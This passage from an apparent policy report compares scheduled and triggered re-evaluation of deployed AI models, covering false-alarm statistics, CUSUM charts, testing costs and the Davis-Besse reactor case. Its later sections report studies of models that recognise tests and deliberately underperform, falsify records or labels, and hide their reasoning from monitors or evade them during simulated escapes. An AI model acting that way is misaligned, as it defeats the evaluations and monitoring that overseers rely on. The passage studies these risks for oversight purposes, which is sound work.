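The table below rates each signal by how early it usually comes, how easily the people who need to act can see it, and how clearly it points to a particular test. The rows are ordered roughly from earliest to latest. "E" marks a rating that is based on evidence, often from only one or two cases, and "J" marks a judgment.

The earliest signals mostly come from decisions that a company or its provider has already made, so a good first rule is to test before each planned change. Incidents and complaints come much later, but they can reveal problems that nobody anticipated.

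| Signal | Early? | Visible? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement notice | High (E) | High (E) | Medium (J) |
| A company's own change to tools, permissions or computation | High (J) | High inside the company (J), low outside (E) | High (J) |
| New version from a provider | Medium (J) | Medium (E) | Low (E) |
| Weakness reported by a tester or researcher | Medium (E) | Low until published (J) | High (E) |
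| Better elicitation method or new threat | Medium (J) | Medium (J) | Medium (J) |
| Incident involving a similar model | Medium (J) | Medium (E) | Medium (E) |
| Shift on a fixed set of prompts | Medium (E) | High (E) | Medium (J) |
| Filter flags and banned accounts | Medium (J) | Low outside the developer (J) | Low (J) |
| Filter outage, without regular test requests | Low (E) | Low (E) | High (J) |
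| Users' complaints | Low (E) | Medium (J) | Low (E) |
| Serious incident involving the model itself | Low (E) | Medium (E) | High (E) |

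## What monitoring, false alarms and re-testing cost

If the retailer followed several of these signals at once, it would often get false alarms. Suppose it measures twenty things about its assistant every week, such as how often it refuses requests, and sets each threshold so that an unchanged assistant crosses it 1% of the time. If the measures are independent, the retailer gets at least one false alarm in 18% of weeks (1 − 0.99²⁰), or more than nine weeks a year. If the measures overlap because several of them use the same conversations, false alarms occur in fewer weeks, but several occur at once.

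Nuclear power plants have the same problem on a larger scale. According to EPRI, an average plant may set more than 100 criteria for the reliability of its equipment. EPRI also says that false alarms may damage the plant's maintenance programme if normal equipment has more than a 10% to 15% chance of breaching a given criterion during a monitoring period, which typically lasts two years. By comparison, each of the retailer's twenty measures would have a 65% chance of giving at least one false alarm over two years.

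The threshold for starting an investigation greatly affects how often false alarms occur. In one of EPRI's examples, a normal turbine fails to start 3% of the time, and staff test it eight times in two years. If a single failure leads to an investigation, the turbine has a 22% chance of causing one. If it takes two failures, the chance falls to 3%.

False alarms can waste time and cause new failures. EPRI warns that engineers who respond to a chance fluctuation may add maintenance that the equipment doesn't need, and mistakes in that work can make failures more common. An AI developer could make the same error by retraining a sound model after a false alarm, since every new version brings its own risks.

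The retailer could tighten each threshold from 1% to 0.05%, which would cut false alarms to about one every two years. But a measure with an 80% chance of catching a certain change each week at the 1% threshold would have only about a 45% chance at 0.05%, so the average wait for an alarm would rise from 1.25 weeks to 2.2.

It could also keep the 1% thresholds and repeat any suspicious measurement on fresh data before calling in experts. An unchanged assistant would fail both tests once in 10,000 checks, which at 1,040 checks a year is about one false alarm in ten years. But a real change would also have to show up twice, so a measure that detects it 80% of the time would confirm it only 64% of the time.

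### Control charts and continual checking

Factories have used control charts for about a century to decide when a process has changed. A chart plots a measurement over time, with limits around its normal average. The basic kind, the Shewhart chart, usually gives an alarm when one result is more than three standard deviations from the average. Each alarm depends on a single result, so the chart is slow to detect a small shift.

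A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations. Let y be how far the latest result is above the normal average, in standard deviations. The chart keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + y − k).

The allowance k is usually half the shift the user wants to detect. In normal operation, it pulls the total back towards zero. If the average rises by one standard deviation and k is 0.5, the total grows by about 0.5 with each result, so it reaches an alarm threshold of 5 after about ten results. A second total detects falls in the average in the same way.

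The online guide *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of results before each chart sounds an alarm. In the last column, the total starts halfway to the threshold.

| Shift in the average | Shewhart chart | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so any alarm is false | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

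The CUSUM detects the small shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects large shifts slightly faster than an ordinary CUSUM, so engineers often use both. The head start is meant for restarting a process after a repair that may not have worked. An AI developer could use it after releasing a new version or fixing a filter.

If the retailer ran one CUSUM chart every night, it would get a false alarm about every fifteen months. With twenty independent charts, it would get one about every 23 nights. These figures also assume that the retailer knows the assistant's normal average and spread, which it would have to estimate from a period when nothing was wrong.

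Ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for this kind of repeated checking. A test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if the tester decides in advance when to look at the result. If someone recalculates the result after every conversation and stops as soon as it looks significant, they will eventually get a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating a test as a series of bets.

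Suppose the retailer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that its assistant now follows 10% of the instructions hidden in emails, rather than the 2% the retailer assumed. Each instruction the assistant follows multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.02, or 5, and each one it resists multiplies the stake by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. If the true rate is still 2%, the bet gains nothing on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the retailer checks the results. If the assistant follows three of the first 24 instructions, the stake is about 21, so the retailer can stop and call in the experts.

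Zhou and colleagues report that tests of this kind sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations. This would help with expert reviews, where each case takes time to judge and the reviewer chooses the next case after seeing the last. They also warn that a pass means only that this reviewer couldn't find a weakness. To conclude that the model has none, we would have to know that the reviewer was good enough to find one.

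The betting test is less suitable for monitoring a system for years. After 200 emails at the normal rate, the stake would typically be less than a thousandth of its starting value, so the test would take a long time to detect a later change. A CUSUM can solve this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls lower. But the retailer then gives up the 5% limit on the chance of ever getting a false alarm and accepts false alarms at some average rate.

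Any method has to trade false alarms against delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) draws on results that set a minimum delay for each false alarm rate, which CUSUM comes close to when false alarms are rare. The minimum is roughly

ln(A)/D,

where A is the average number of observations between false alarms, and D is the average amount that each observation after the change adds to the logarithm of the stake. Suppose the retailer tests 100 emails a night and accepts one false alarm a year. It needs about 125 emails to detect a rise from 2% to 10%. If it wants only one false alarm in ten years, it needs about 152, so it gives up very little speed. To detect a rise from 2% to 3% with one false alarm a year, it needs about 4,700 emails, or 47 nights.

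A better measurement can reduce the delay without adding false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* tested ways to detect the point in an answer where a model starts to make things up. Among the cases it caught, a CUSUM built on a trained detector took 11 to 13 tokens (words or word fragments) to raise an alarm. A simpler detector with the same false alarm rate took 31 tokens, and the theoretical minimum was about 1.3.

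*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) used a small open model to test a monitor that stays valid under continual checking. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 queries in every run with a harmful change and raised none in the runs without drift. A popular chatbot handles 5,000 queries very quickly, but the retailer replays only 200 a night and would need 25 nights. The experiment used multiple-choice questions with known answers, whereas someone would have to judge many of the assistant's replies.

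A company can also avoid some costly interventions by ignoring harmless changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes tests that do this by responding only when performance gets worse. The cost of a false alarm also depends on the response. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests that an alarm could lead to recalibration, a switch to a backup, an audit, human review or the suspension of one feature. Switching off attachments for an hour after a false alarm costs far less than bringing in a team of experts for a month.

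### Rare failures are too rare to count

All of these methods need enough failures to compare. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model's failure rate has risen from p₁ to p₂ between two rounds of testing. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of samples it needs in each round is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

A re-test needs about 2,300 samples per round to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%. If the retailer replays 200 conversations a night, each round takes twelve nights. If a person needs five minutes to judge each answer, judging a round takes about 190 hours. A company that already knows the old rate precisely needs only about 980 new samples, but a newly released model has no earlier results to supply that rate.

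The required sample sizes become impractical when failures are rare. The company needs to sample more than 2.3 million conversations per round to detect a rise from one failure in 100,000 conversations to two. A normal round of 2,300 would have only about a 2% chance of containing at least one failure at the old rate, and less than a 5% chance at the new one.

A test round with no failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. If a company finds none in n independent samples, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 2,300 clean samples, the true rate could still be about one in 770. At that rate, a service with a million similar conversations a day would have about 1,300 failures daily.

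EPRI describes the same difficulty with pumps. If a group of pumps has two failures in three pump-years of operation, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.12 to 2.1 failures per pump-year. With 14 failures in 21 pump-years, the average is the same but the range narrows to 0.40 to 1.04. EPRI concludes that a plant can't meaningfully track the failure rate of a few reliable items over one or two years. It recommends investigating every failure of critical equipment where possible, because a trend takes too long to appear.

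An AI company should do the same with catastrophic behaviour. A single case of a model helping to build a weapon, or a near miss, should start an investigation even though it reveals little about the failure rate. Experts can also look for such behaviour by creating conditions that make it more likely. This shows whether the behaviour is possible, but not how often it will happen in normal use. Neither approach gives the company a number it could safely track each month while waiting for it to cross a threshold.

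### What tests and monitoring cost

Checking only whether a model has changed is the cheapest kind of monitoring. At GPT-4.1's prices, the hourly checks of next-word probabilities that Chauvin and colleagues used would cost $0.14 a year for each endpoint, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. But only 23% of the endpoints that they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many model providers, return these probabilities.

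Chauvin and colleagues also developed a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts for which two possible first words of the answer are almost equally likely, so a small change in the model can change which word it gives. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint a year. When they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, eight showed a lasting change, a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint a year. The host's public log confirmed that one of the eight had switched to an entirely different model under the same name. A project that ran ordinary benchmarks on five models every day stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

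These cheap methods can detect tiny changes, but they don't show whether a change is harmful. At 2.4 changes a year, a company that ran a $200,000 re-evaluation after each one would spend $480,000 a year responding to an alarm system that costs less than a dollar. It would do better to follow each alarm with a light check for harmful behaviour.

Tests of what a model can do cost far more. One run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, costs several hundred dollars according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and thousands for some models according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). The other figures in the table come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

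| Test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one pass | Several hundred dollars, or thousands for some models |
| GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, one run | $8 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, once each | $40,000 |
| The same nine models and benchmarks, eight times each | $320,000 |

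Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes an agent whose score falls from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed on all of eight runs. Safety testers look for harmful runs instead of successful ones, since one in eight may be enough to make a model unacceptable.

Evaluators can shorten benchmarks of simple questions enough to cut computation 100- to 200-fold and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction is only about 2- to 3.5-fold. These reductions may not be possible in re-evaluation, because a test that reliably ranks models may not be precise enough to show whether one model has crossed a safety limit.

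The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool that stops a test when further runs would add little. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved 57% to 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks without affecting the scores. The savings would be smaller in a test with few planned runs. The tool also requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since a single rare success may be what evaluators most need to know. It will therefore save less on many of the tests that matter most for safety.

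Thorough tests are also becoming more expensive because newer models benefit from more computation. AISI found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens in cybersecurity tests. A developer that raises its token limit tenfold may pay about ten times as much for each test.

Meanwhile, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score is falling between 9- and 900-fold a year, Cottier estimates in a short talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. He expects thorough and timely testing of new capabilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. If both trends continue, light checks on familiar tasks will keep getting cheaper while full re-evaluations of the most capable models get more expensive.

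Live monitoring can cost much more than a nightly replay, particularly if a second model grades every step an agent takes. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites an estimate that evaluation can easily take 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on running language models. For a company that spends $1 million a year on running them, this would be $100,000 to $150,000, excluding the cost of investigating alarms.

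### When monitoring pays in industry

Engineers have long compared the cost of maintaining machines on fixed dates with the cost of monitoring their condition. In *The influence of practical factors on the benefits of condition-based maintenance*, de Jonge, Teunter and Tinga (2017) reviewed earlier comparisons and ran their own calculations. They found that the benefit of monitoring depends strongly on how a machine deteriorates, how serious a failure is, how long it takes to prepare for maintenance, how accurate the measurements are, and how much the level of deterioration that causes failure varies.

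Most of these conditions are less favourable for AI. Models can change overnight, many measurements depend on human judgment, and companies need time to bring in experts. The point of failure also varies, because a refusal rate of 95% might cause no harm for months until a determined attacker arrives. The severity of a failure is the main factor that could favour monitoring, provided the monitoring catches the failures that matter.

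De Jonge and colleagues also advise companies to weigh the benefit of monitoring against its cost over the equipment's whole life. This is harder for AI models, because a model may stay in service for only a year or two. A company that has to build a new baseline for every version may have little time to use each one.

Maintenance can also make things worse by taking equipment out of service. EPRI gives the example of a safety system that a plant needs for about 7,000 hours a year. Each extra hour of maintenance during that time makes the system unavailable for 1/7,000, or 0.014%, of the time it is needed. The extra hour is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of failure by more than that. The best amount of maintenance is therefore less than the amount that would maximize reliability.

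Re-evaluation has similar side effects if a company restricts its model during testing. Customers have to wait while the retailer's staff approve every refund by hand. The experts testing the model also can't examine another system in the meantime, so testing as often as the company's budget allows isn't necessarily the safest choice.

### Comparing a schedule with a mix

A simple model can show when monitoring is worth paying for. Suppose a full re-evaluation costs C and finds every problem. Harmful changes arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and each causes harm at a rate of h dollars a year until someone finds it. If the company tests every T years, a change lasts T/2 years on average, so the yearly cost of testing and harm is

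C/T + λhT/2.

Frequent tests increase the first term, and infrequent tests increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when

T = √(2C/λh).

Suppose a test costs $200,000 (C), one change occurs a year (λ), and an undetected change does $1.2 million of harm a year (h). The best interval between tests is 0.58 years, or about seven months, and the total cost is $0.69 million a year. Half of that is spent on tests, and the other half is harm from undetected changes.

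Now suppose the company also pays $150,000 a year for monitoring, which catches 80% of harmful changes and gives one false alarm a year. The company takes half a month to find and fix each change that monitoring catches. After every alarm, true or false, it runs a $200,000 test to look only for that alarm's cause. The company still needs scheduled re-evaluations to find the other 20% of harmful changes, but it can run them less often. The table gives the yearly cost of this mix in millions of dollars, including the cost if each change does five times as much harm.

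| | Harm of $1.2 million a year per change | Harm of $6 million a year per change |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Tests after alarms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Harm from changes that monitoring catches | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Scheduled tests, and harm from changes that monitoring misses | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| **Total for the mix** | **0.86** | **1.40** |
| **Total for the best schedule alone** | **0.69** | **1.55** |
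| Maximum interval in the mix | 15.5 months | 6.9 months |
| Interval with the schedule alone | 6.9 months | 3.1 months |

At the lower level of harm, the schedule alone is cheaper than the mix. Even if monitoring were free, the mix would cost slightly more because of the tests that follow alarms. At the higher level, faster detection saves enough to pay for the monitoring and those tests. The two policies cost the same when each change does harm at a rate of about $3.1 million a year.

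These inputs are illustrative. A small company could divide all the dollar figures by ten and get the same intervals, so the comparison depends on the relative sizes of the costs. It also depends heavily on how much harm each change does and how often harmful changes occur. If one occurred only every ten years and did harm at a rate of $1.2 million a year, the schedule would cost $0.22 million a year and the mix $0.47 million.

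The number of false alarms matters just as much. At the higher level of harm, a second false alarm each year would raise the cost of the mix to $1.60 million, more than the schedule costs. With nine false alarms a year, as in the example of twenty weekly measures, the mix would cost about $3.0 million. A company that plans to run a full-price test after every alarm should therefore confirm each alarm with a cheaper check first.

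It can also reduce the cost of each response. If a targeted test cost $50,000, the mix would cost $0.59 million at the lower level of harm and $1.13 million at the higher one, less than the schedule in both cases. That price may be realistic for a specific alarm, such as one about refunds, but an alarm that shows only that something has changed could require a much broader investigation.

At $6 million, monitoring also has to catch at least two-thirds of the harmful changes for the mix to be cheaper than the schedule. Nobody has published a good estimate of the share of dangerous changes to AI models that monitoring catches, and some cases where monitoring failed give little reason to assume it is 80%.

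The exact interval matters much less. If the company tests twice as often as it should, or half as often, the schedule costs only 25% more than the best one. At the lower level of harm, testing every six months costs $0.70 million a year, and testing once a year costs $0.80 million. A company that knows the harm only to within a factor of four can still choose a reasonable interval, because the best interval depends on the square root of the harm.

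The assumption that a full re-evaluation finds every harmful change is much too generous. Suppose each scheduled test independently catches 80% of the harmful changes present, while a test run after an alarm still finds the alarm's cause. At the lower level of harm, the schedule would cost $0.85 million and the mix $0.93 million. At the higher level, the schedule would cost $1.90 million and the mix $1.56 million. Imperfect tests add more to the schedule's cost because scheduled tests are its only way of finding changes.

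Triggers alone could cost less than the mix if missed changes come to light without a test. If that takes a year, triggers alone would cost $0.79 million at the lower level of harm, which is less than the mix but more than the schedule. At the higher level, they would cost $1.91 million, the most of the three. A capability that nobody notices until an attacker uses it might stay hidden for much longer than a year.

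The cost model also stops being useful at very high levels of harm. Above about $76 million a year per change, the schedule becomes cheaper than the mix again, but only because the formula requires a full re-evaluation at least every 26 days, which is too often for a team that needs a month for each one. For harm this serious, limiting what the AI model can do would be a better use of money than either policy.

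Some harms can't sensibly be priced. A company running a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could instead limit the share of time a safeguard may be down, as in the earlier filter example. It could then use the cost model to find the cheapest way to meet that limit, but not to decide how many deaths would justify a test.

Even when the harm has a price, the company may not pay it. If customers and strangers bear three-quarters of the $1.2 million, the cheapest schedule for a company that counts only its own losses is to test every fourteen months instead of every seven.

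## Can dates and triggers be trusted?

A company that doesn't pay for all the harm its model does may test too rarely, or it may test on schedule but arrange for the model to pass.

Suppose the retailer's insurer sends an outside tester on June 1. In the last week of May, a manager lowers the refund limit and switches off attachments, then restores both a week after the visit. The tester's report is accurate for June 1 but misleading about the rest of the quarter. An AI developer has more ways to do this, such as holding back updates, giving the evaluators an unusually cautious version, or releasing its riskiest feature once they have left. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team with a test on Monday will naturally put off a risky change until Tuesday. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments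 that draw on private information.

Some preparation is welcome. If the retailer repairs a filter because a test is approaching, and the repair lasts, its customers are safer even before the test. Testers can discourage temporary repairs by asking for records as well as a demonstration, which takes little extra effort. With a log of every change to the assistant's settings since March, a tester visiting for one day could review all three months and see that the refund limit fell in May, provided the retailer can't edit the log.

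### Triggers that depend on an admission

Companies can't prepare for an unexpected trigger, but they can overlook it or deny it. Someone has to notice the event, accept that it meets the definition, and tell the people who would run the test. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, only 73% of events lead to a test, which is less than the 78% needed for triggers alone to beat a six-month schedule in the earlier example.

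The people involved may also have reasons to let a step fail. A manager with a launch next week would rather call a change minor, or split it into four that each look minor. Rules that take effect when a developer learns of a problem create a subtler incentive to monitor models less, since a developer that does so will learn of fewer problems. A regulator could reduce that incentive by setting a minimum standard of monitoring.

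Even an honest retailer might miss its trigger, because the provider controls when the assistant changes and the retailer can't tell from the assistant's answers that an old audit no longer applies. Facchini calls the change version drift when the provider keeps the model but runs it differently, and product drift when the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. The retailer is accountable for the assistant in both cases.

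### Arriving without notice

One obvious way to limit preparation is to check without warning, as inspectors in other industries do. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, may carry out some of its routine inspections unannounced. Food hygiene officers in Britain normally turn up without notice, as does the US Food and Drug Administration at most American drug factories. For years the FDA usually told foreign factories in advance, but in 2025 it said it would make more surprise visits abroad. One option in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* is for evaluators to choose when they visit AI developers.

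If a company weakens its safeguards for 30% of the year and restores them before each announced visit, inspectors will never catch it in four announced visits, but they have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of catching it in four visits on random days. Inspectors can visit less often if the penalty is large. A company that saves $1 million a year by weakening its safeguards, and would lose $5 million if caught, has no financial reason to do so if its yearly chance of being caught is above 20%.

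Random dates are worse at finding honest mistakes. The table compares three ways of scheduling four visits a year, assuming that faults begin at random times and every visit finds any that are present.

| Timing of visits | Average time before a visit finds a fault | Longest possible gap | When the company knows it is safe from a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 13 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 13 weeks | Until the next date |
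| One random day in each quarter | 7.6 weeks | Almost 26 weeks | From each visit to the end of the quarter |
| Completely random, four a year on average | 13 weeks | No limit | Never |

Completely random visits take twice as long on average to find a fault as evenly spaced ones, because some gaps are long and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. Visiting on one random day in each quarter adds only about a week to the average delay. After a visit in the first week of January, though, the company would know it was free from inspection until April, so the inspector should occasionally make a second visit in the same quarter.

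The practical difficulties depend on what the evaluator wants to test. Anyone can test a public chatbot's filters from an ordinary account without the developer knowing. But the evaluator may breach the provider's terms or lose the account after asking about weapons. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect good-faith researchers from such consequences.

Unannounced visits are harder to manage inside a company. The one engineer who understands the monitoring system may be on holiday, the system may be halfway through an update, and somebody has to escort the visitors. A full re-evaluation with human participants takes weeks to arrange, so it could not be unannounced. Unannounced visits suit short checks of a single safeguard. A permanent team of outside evaluators could make these visits easier to arrange, since it would only have to decide that morning which records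 to ask for.

### How the US oversees its reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined scheduled inspections with triggered ones since April 2000. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes the system as it stood in 2002. Every plant received baseline inspections, whatever its record. Inspectors carried out supplemental inspections if they found a problem of more than low safety significance or if a performance indicator crossed its threshold. Plant operators measured and reported these indicators themselves. An indicator in its normal range was rated green, and one in the next range was rated white.

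This system replaced one in which the NRC's regional offices could also order extra inspections wherever they suspected trouble. The offices didn't have to use this power, and they often didn't. The NRC had a special procedure for checking how plants prevented acid corrosion, but its inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The agency cancelled the procedure in September 2001 because it was rarely used.

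### The hole at Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a crack in one of the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid. The acid had eaten through 6.63 inches of steel, over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which wasn't designed for the purpose, was left to hold back the high-pressure water.

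The official leak indicator gave no warning. It was green as long as unidentified leaks from the cooling system stayed below 0.5 gallons a minute, half the permitted limit. After May 1999 the monthly average was between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute, above the normal level of less than 0.1 but still green. Earlier in 1999 the rate had peaked at 0.8, which would have turned the indicator white and led to an inspection if the new system had started by then. Even with an inspection, the inspectors might have looked no further than the main cause of the peak, a change to some valve piping that the plant soon reversed.

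The threshold was suited to the danger of running short of water, and a loss of 0.2 gallons a minute is small by that measure. But tests had shown that a leak too small to measure directly could corrode steel by about four inches a year. At that rate, acid would get through the lid in about 20 months, and staff inspected the lid during refuelling shutdowns, which were two years apart. The actual damage was slower on average, going by the estimate the task force used, which put its start around 1996.

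There were many other signs. Boric acid clogged the air coolers in the reactor building so badly that staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002 while the reactor was running. Staff normally replaced the filters in the radiation monitors once a month, but from late 1998 they had to replace them every week or two, and at times every day. From May 1999 the filters collected a reddish-brown material, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide, or rust. During the 2000 shutdown, staff found about 15 gallons of red and brown deposits on the reactor. In 2001 one of the plant's engineers gave a talk about an earlier corrosion incident there and included the failure to recognise such deposits among its lessons.

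Scheduled inspections missed the problem too. An NRC inspector examined a weld on the lid in April 2000, the same week the plant filmed the deposits, and later didn't recall seeing anything unusual. The NRC's senior inspector at the plant knew about the deposits but didn't tell his supervisor. In 2001 an inspection team used one-line summaries to choose which of the plant's problem reports to follow up, and the summary of the report on the deposits left out their colour and quantity. The plant's own auditors praised the cleaning of the lid without looking at it. Staff had removed the cleaning equipment after a day and put the lid back on schedule, with acid still on it.

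A signal triggered the inspection that finally led to the discovery. In spring 2001 a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, and the NRC asked similar plants to check theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait for its next scheduled shutdown, in spring 2002. The NRC began preparing an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until February 16 with extra precautions. Inspectors found cracks, but workers discovered the hole only because a nozzle tipped over during repairs. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary from the US Department of Energy, describes the discovery of the hole as chance.

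Davis-Besse is therefore strong evidence against relying on a few numerical indicators, but it doesn't show that fixed dates would have been enough. Inspectors came on schedule and missed the problem, partly because everyone considered Davis-Besse a good plant and the regional office was busy with other plants. The task force concluded that the event was preventable and that the NRC had failed to combine what its own staff knew. Both conclusions are easier to reach in hindsight, and a single near-disaster can't show how often the same system worked.

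One of the task force's recommendations would transfer well to AI. It wanted the NRC to consider an indicator that tracked the number, size and duration of known leaks a plant had failed to fix. An AI company could similarly count the odd results it has noticed but not explained. If the retailer's nightly replay produced two strange answers a night for three months, the nightly count might never cross a threshold, but three months without an explanation would be a good reason to call in the experts. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page records that senior managers endorsed all but two of the 51 recommendations.

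### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave better if it suspects it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied versions of its o3 model from different points in a stage of training meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. It gave them tests of whether they would misbehave, which o3 had not been trained on. As training progressed, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

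In another experiment from the same work, the researchers told the model that it was taking a test and that its score would affect whether OpenAI released it. As training went on, the model reasoned about the test more and more when a high score would block the release, but not when a low score would. When a high score would block it, the version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released underperformed on purpose in 10.8% of samples. With many triggers, a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities similarly leads to more testing or a delay, so a model that underperformed on purpose in a real evaluation could keep its score below the threshold.

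It isn't necessarily reassuring when a model mentions oversight or scoring less often. In one test, the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between the end of capability training and the model's release, the share of samples in which it reasoned about oversight or scoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share in which it misbehaved fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

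The pattern also appears outside OpenAI. In work from the company Goodfire and AISI, Aranguri and Bloom compared two versions of an open model, OLMo 3, that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The later version mentioned being in a test about twice as often as the earlier one. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) followed such remarks through the stages of the model's training. They were almost absent in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Training on example answers made them much more common, a later stage suppressed them, and reinforcement learning brought them back.

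*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes what models do, and calls it mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little effect on how open models behaved in benchmarks, whereas Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. In another experiment, researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations work, and the models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. Counting the times a model mentions a test could therefore overstate the problem or miss it.

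Evaluators have begun to discount good results for this reason. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, which summarises its tests for deceptive behaviour, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, and Apollo had only three days with it. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A developer that had scheduled this test would have met its deadline but learned very little about whether the model was aligned.

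### What monitors can still see

Live monitoring observes real work, but that may not be enough to avoid the problem. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can trigger automatic safeguards or human review when it detects worrying behaviour. Monitors commonly read both an agent's actions and its written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

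Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers ask. In simulated tests where researchers told models to escape a restricted environment, recent models more often avoided detection by a monitor that saw only their actions. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, a model considered whether it was being evaluated.

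These results show what models can do when instructed, but AISI has no figures for how often they do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, particularly where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended, which makes oversight during use more important just as it is becoming harder.

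### Which policy suffers more

Test awareness weakens both schedules and triggers when they depend on how a model behaves on tasks set by evaluators. Keeping the date unannounced can stop a company from preparing, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a model recognises a test by its contents and needs no preparation.

More testing helps only if the model fails to recognise some of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the runs it does. If it recognises half of the runs at random, evaluators need about 300 runs instead of 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. A developer could afford to double the number of runs. But if the model recognises every scenario of that kind, no number of runs will reveal the misbehaviour.

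Weaker monitoring is mainly a problem for triggers. As monitors miss more, re-evaluations that depend on an alarm happen later, while scheduled ones go ahead regardless. This strengthens the case for a maximum interval between re-evaluations, although the scheduled test then has to find what the monitor missed. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, covers incident investigations as well as audits and monitoring. A review after an incident also relies on records of what the model did and why. METR's investigators at OpenAI, for example, drew heavily on the models' written reasoning.

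Both policies are more reliable when they depend on facts outside the model. A new version, a new permission and a stolen refund are good triggers whatever the model believes about its situation. For a scheduled check, the retailer can send its server a refund request above the limit every month and see whether the server blocks it. Samples of real conversations are also useful. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed reasoning about oversight or scoring in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of replies in a sample from ChatGPT, though models may reason this way without writing it down. But few real conversations give a model an opportunity to do serious harm.

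A developer could also make a rise in test awareness a trigger. If a safety case assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, a jump from 2% to 20% in how often the model says it is being tested undermines that assumption. The developer should then look for another kind of evidence before relying on the old result.

### Proposed remedies

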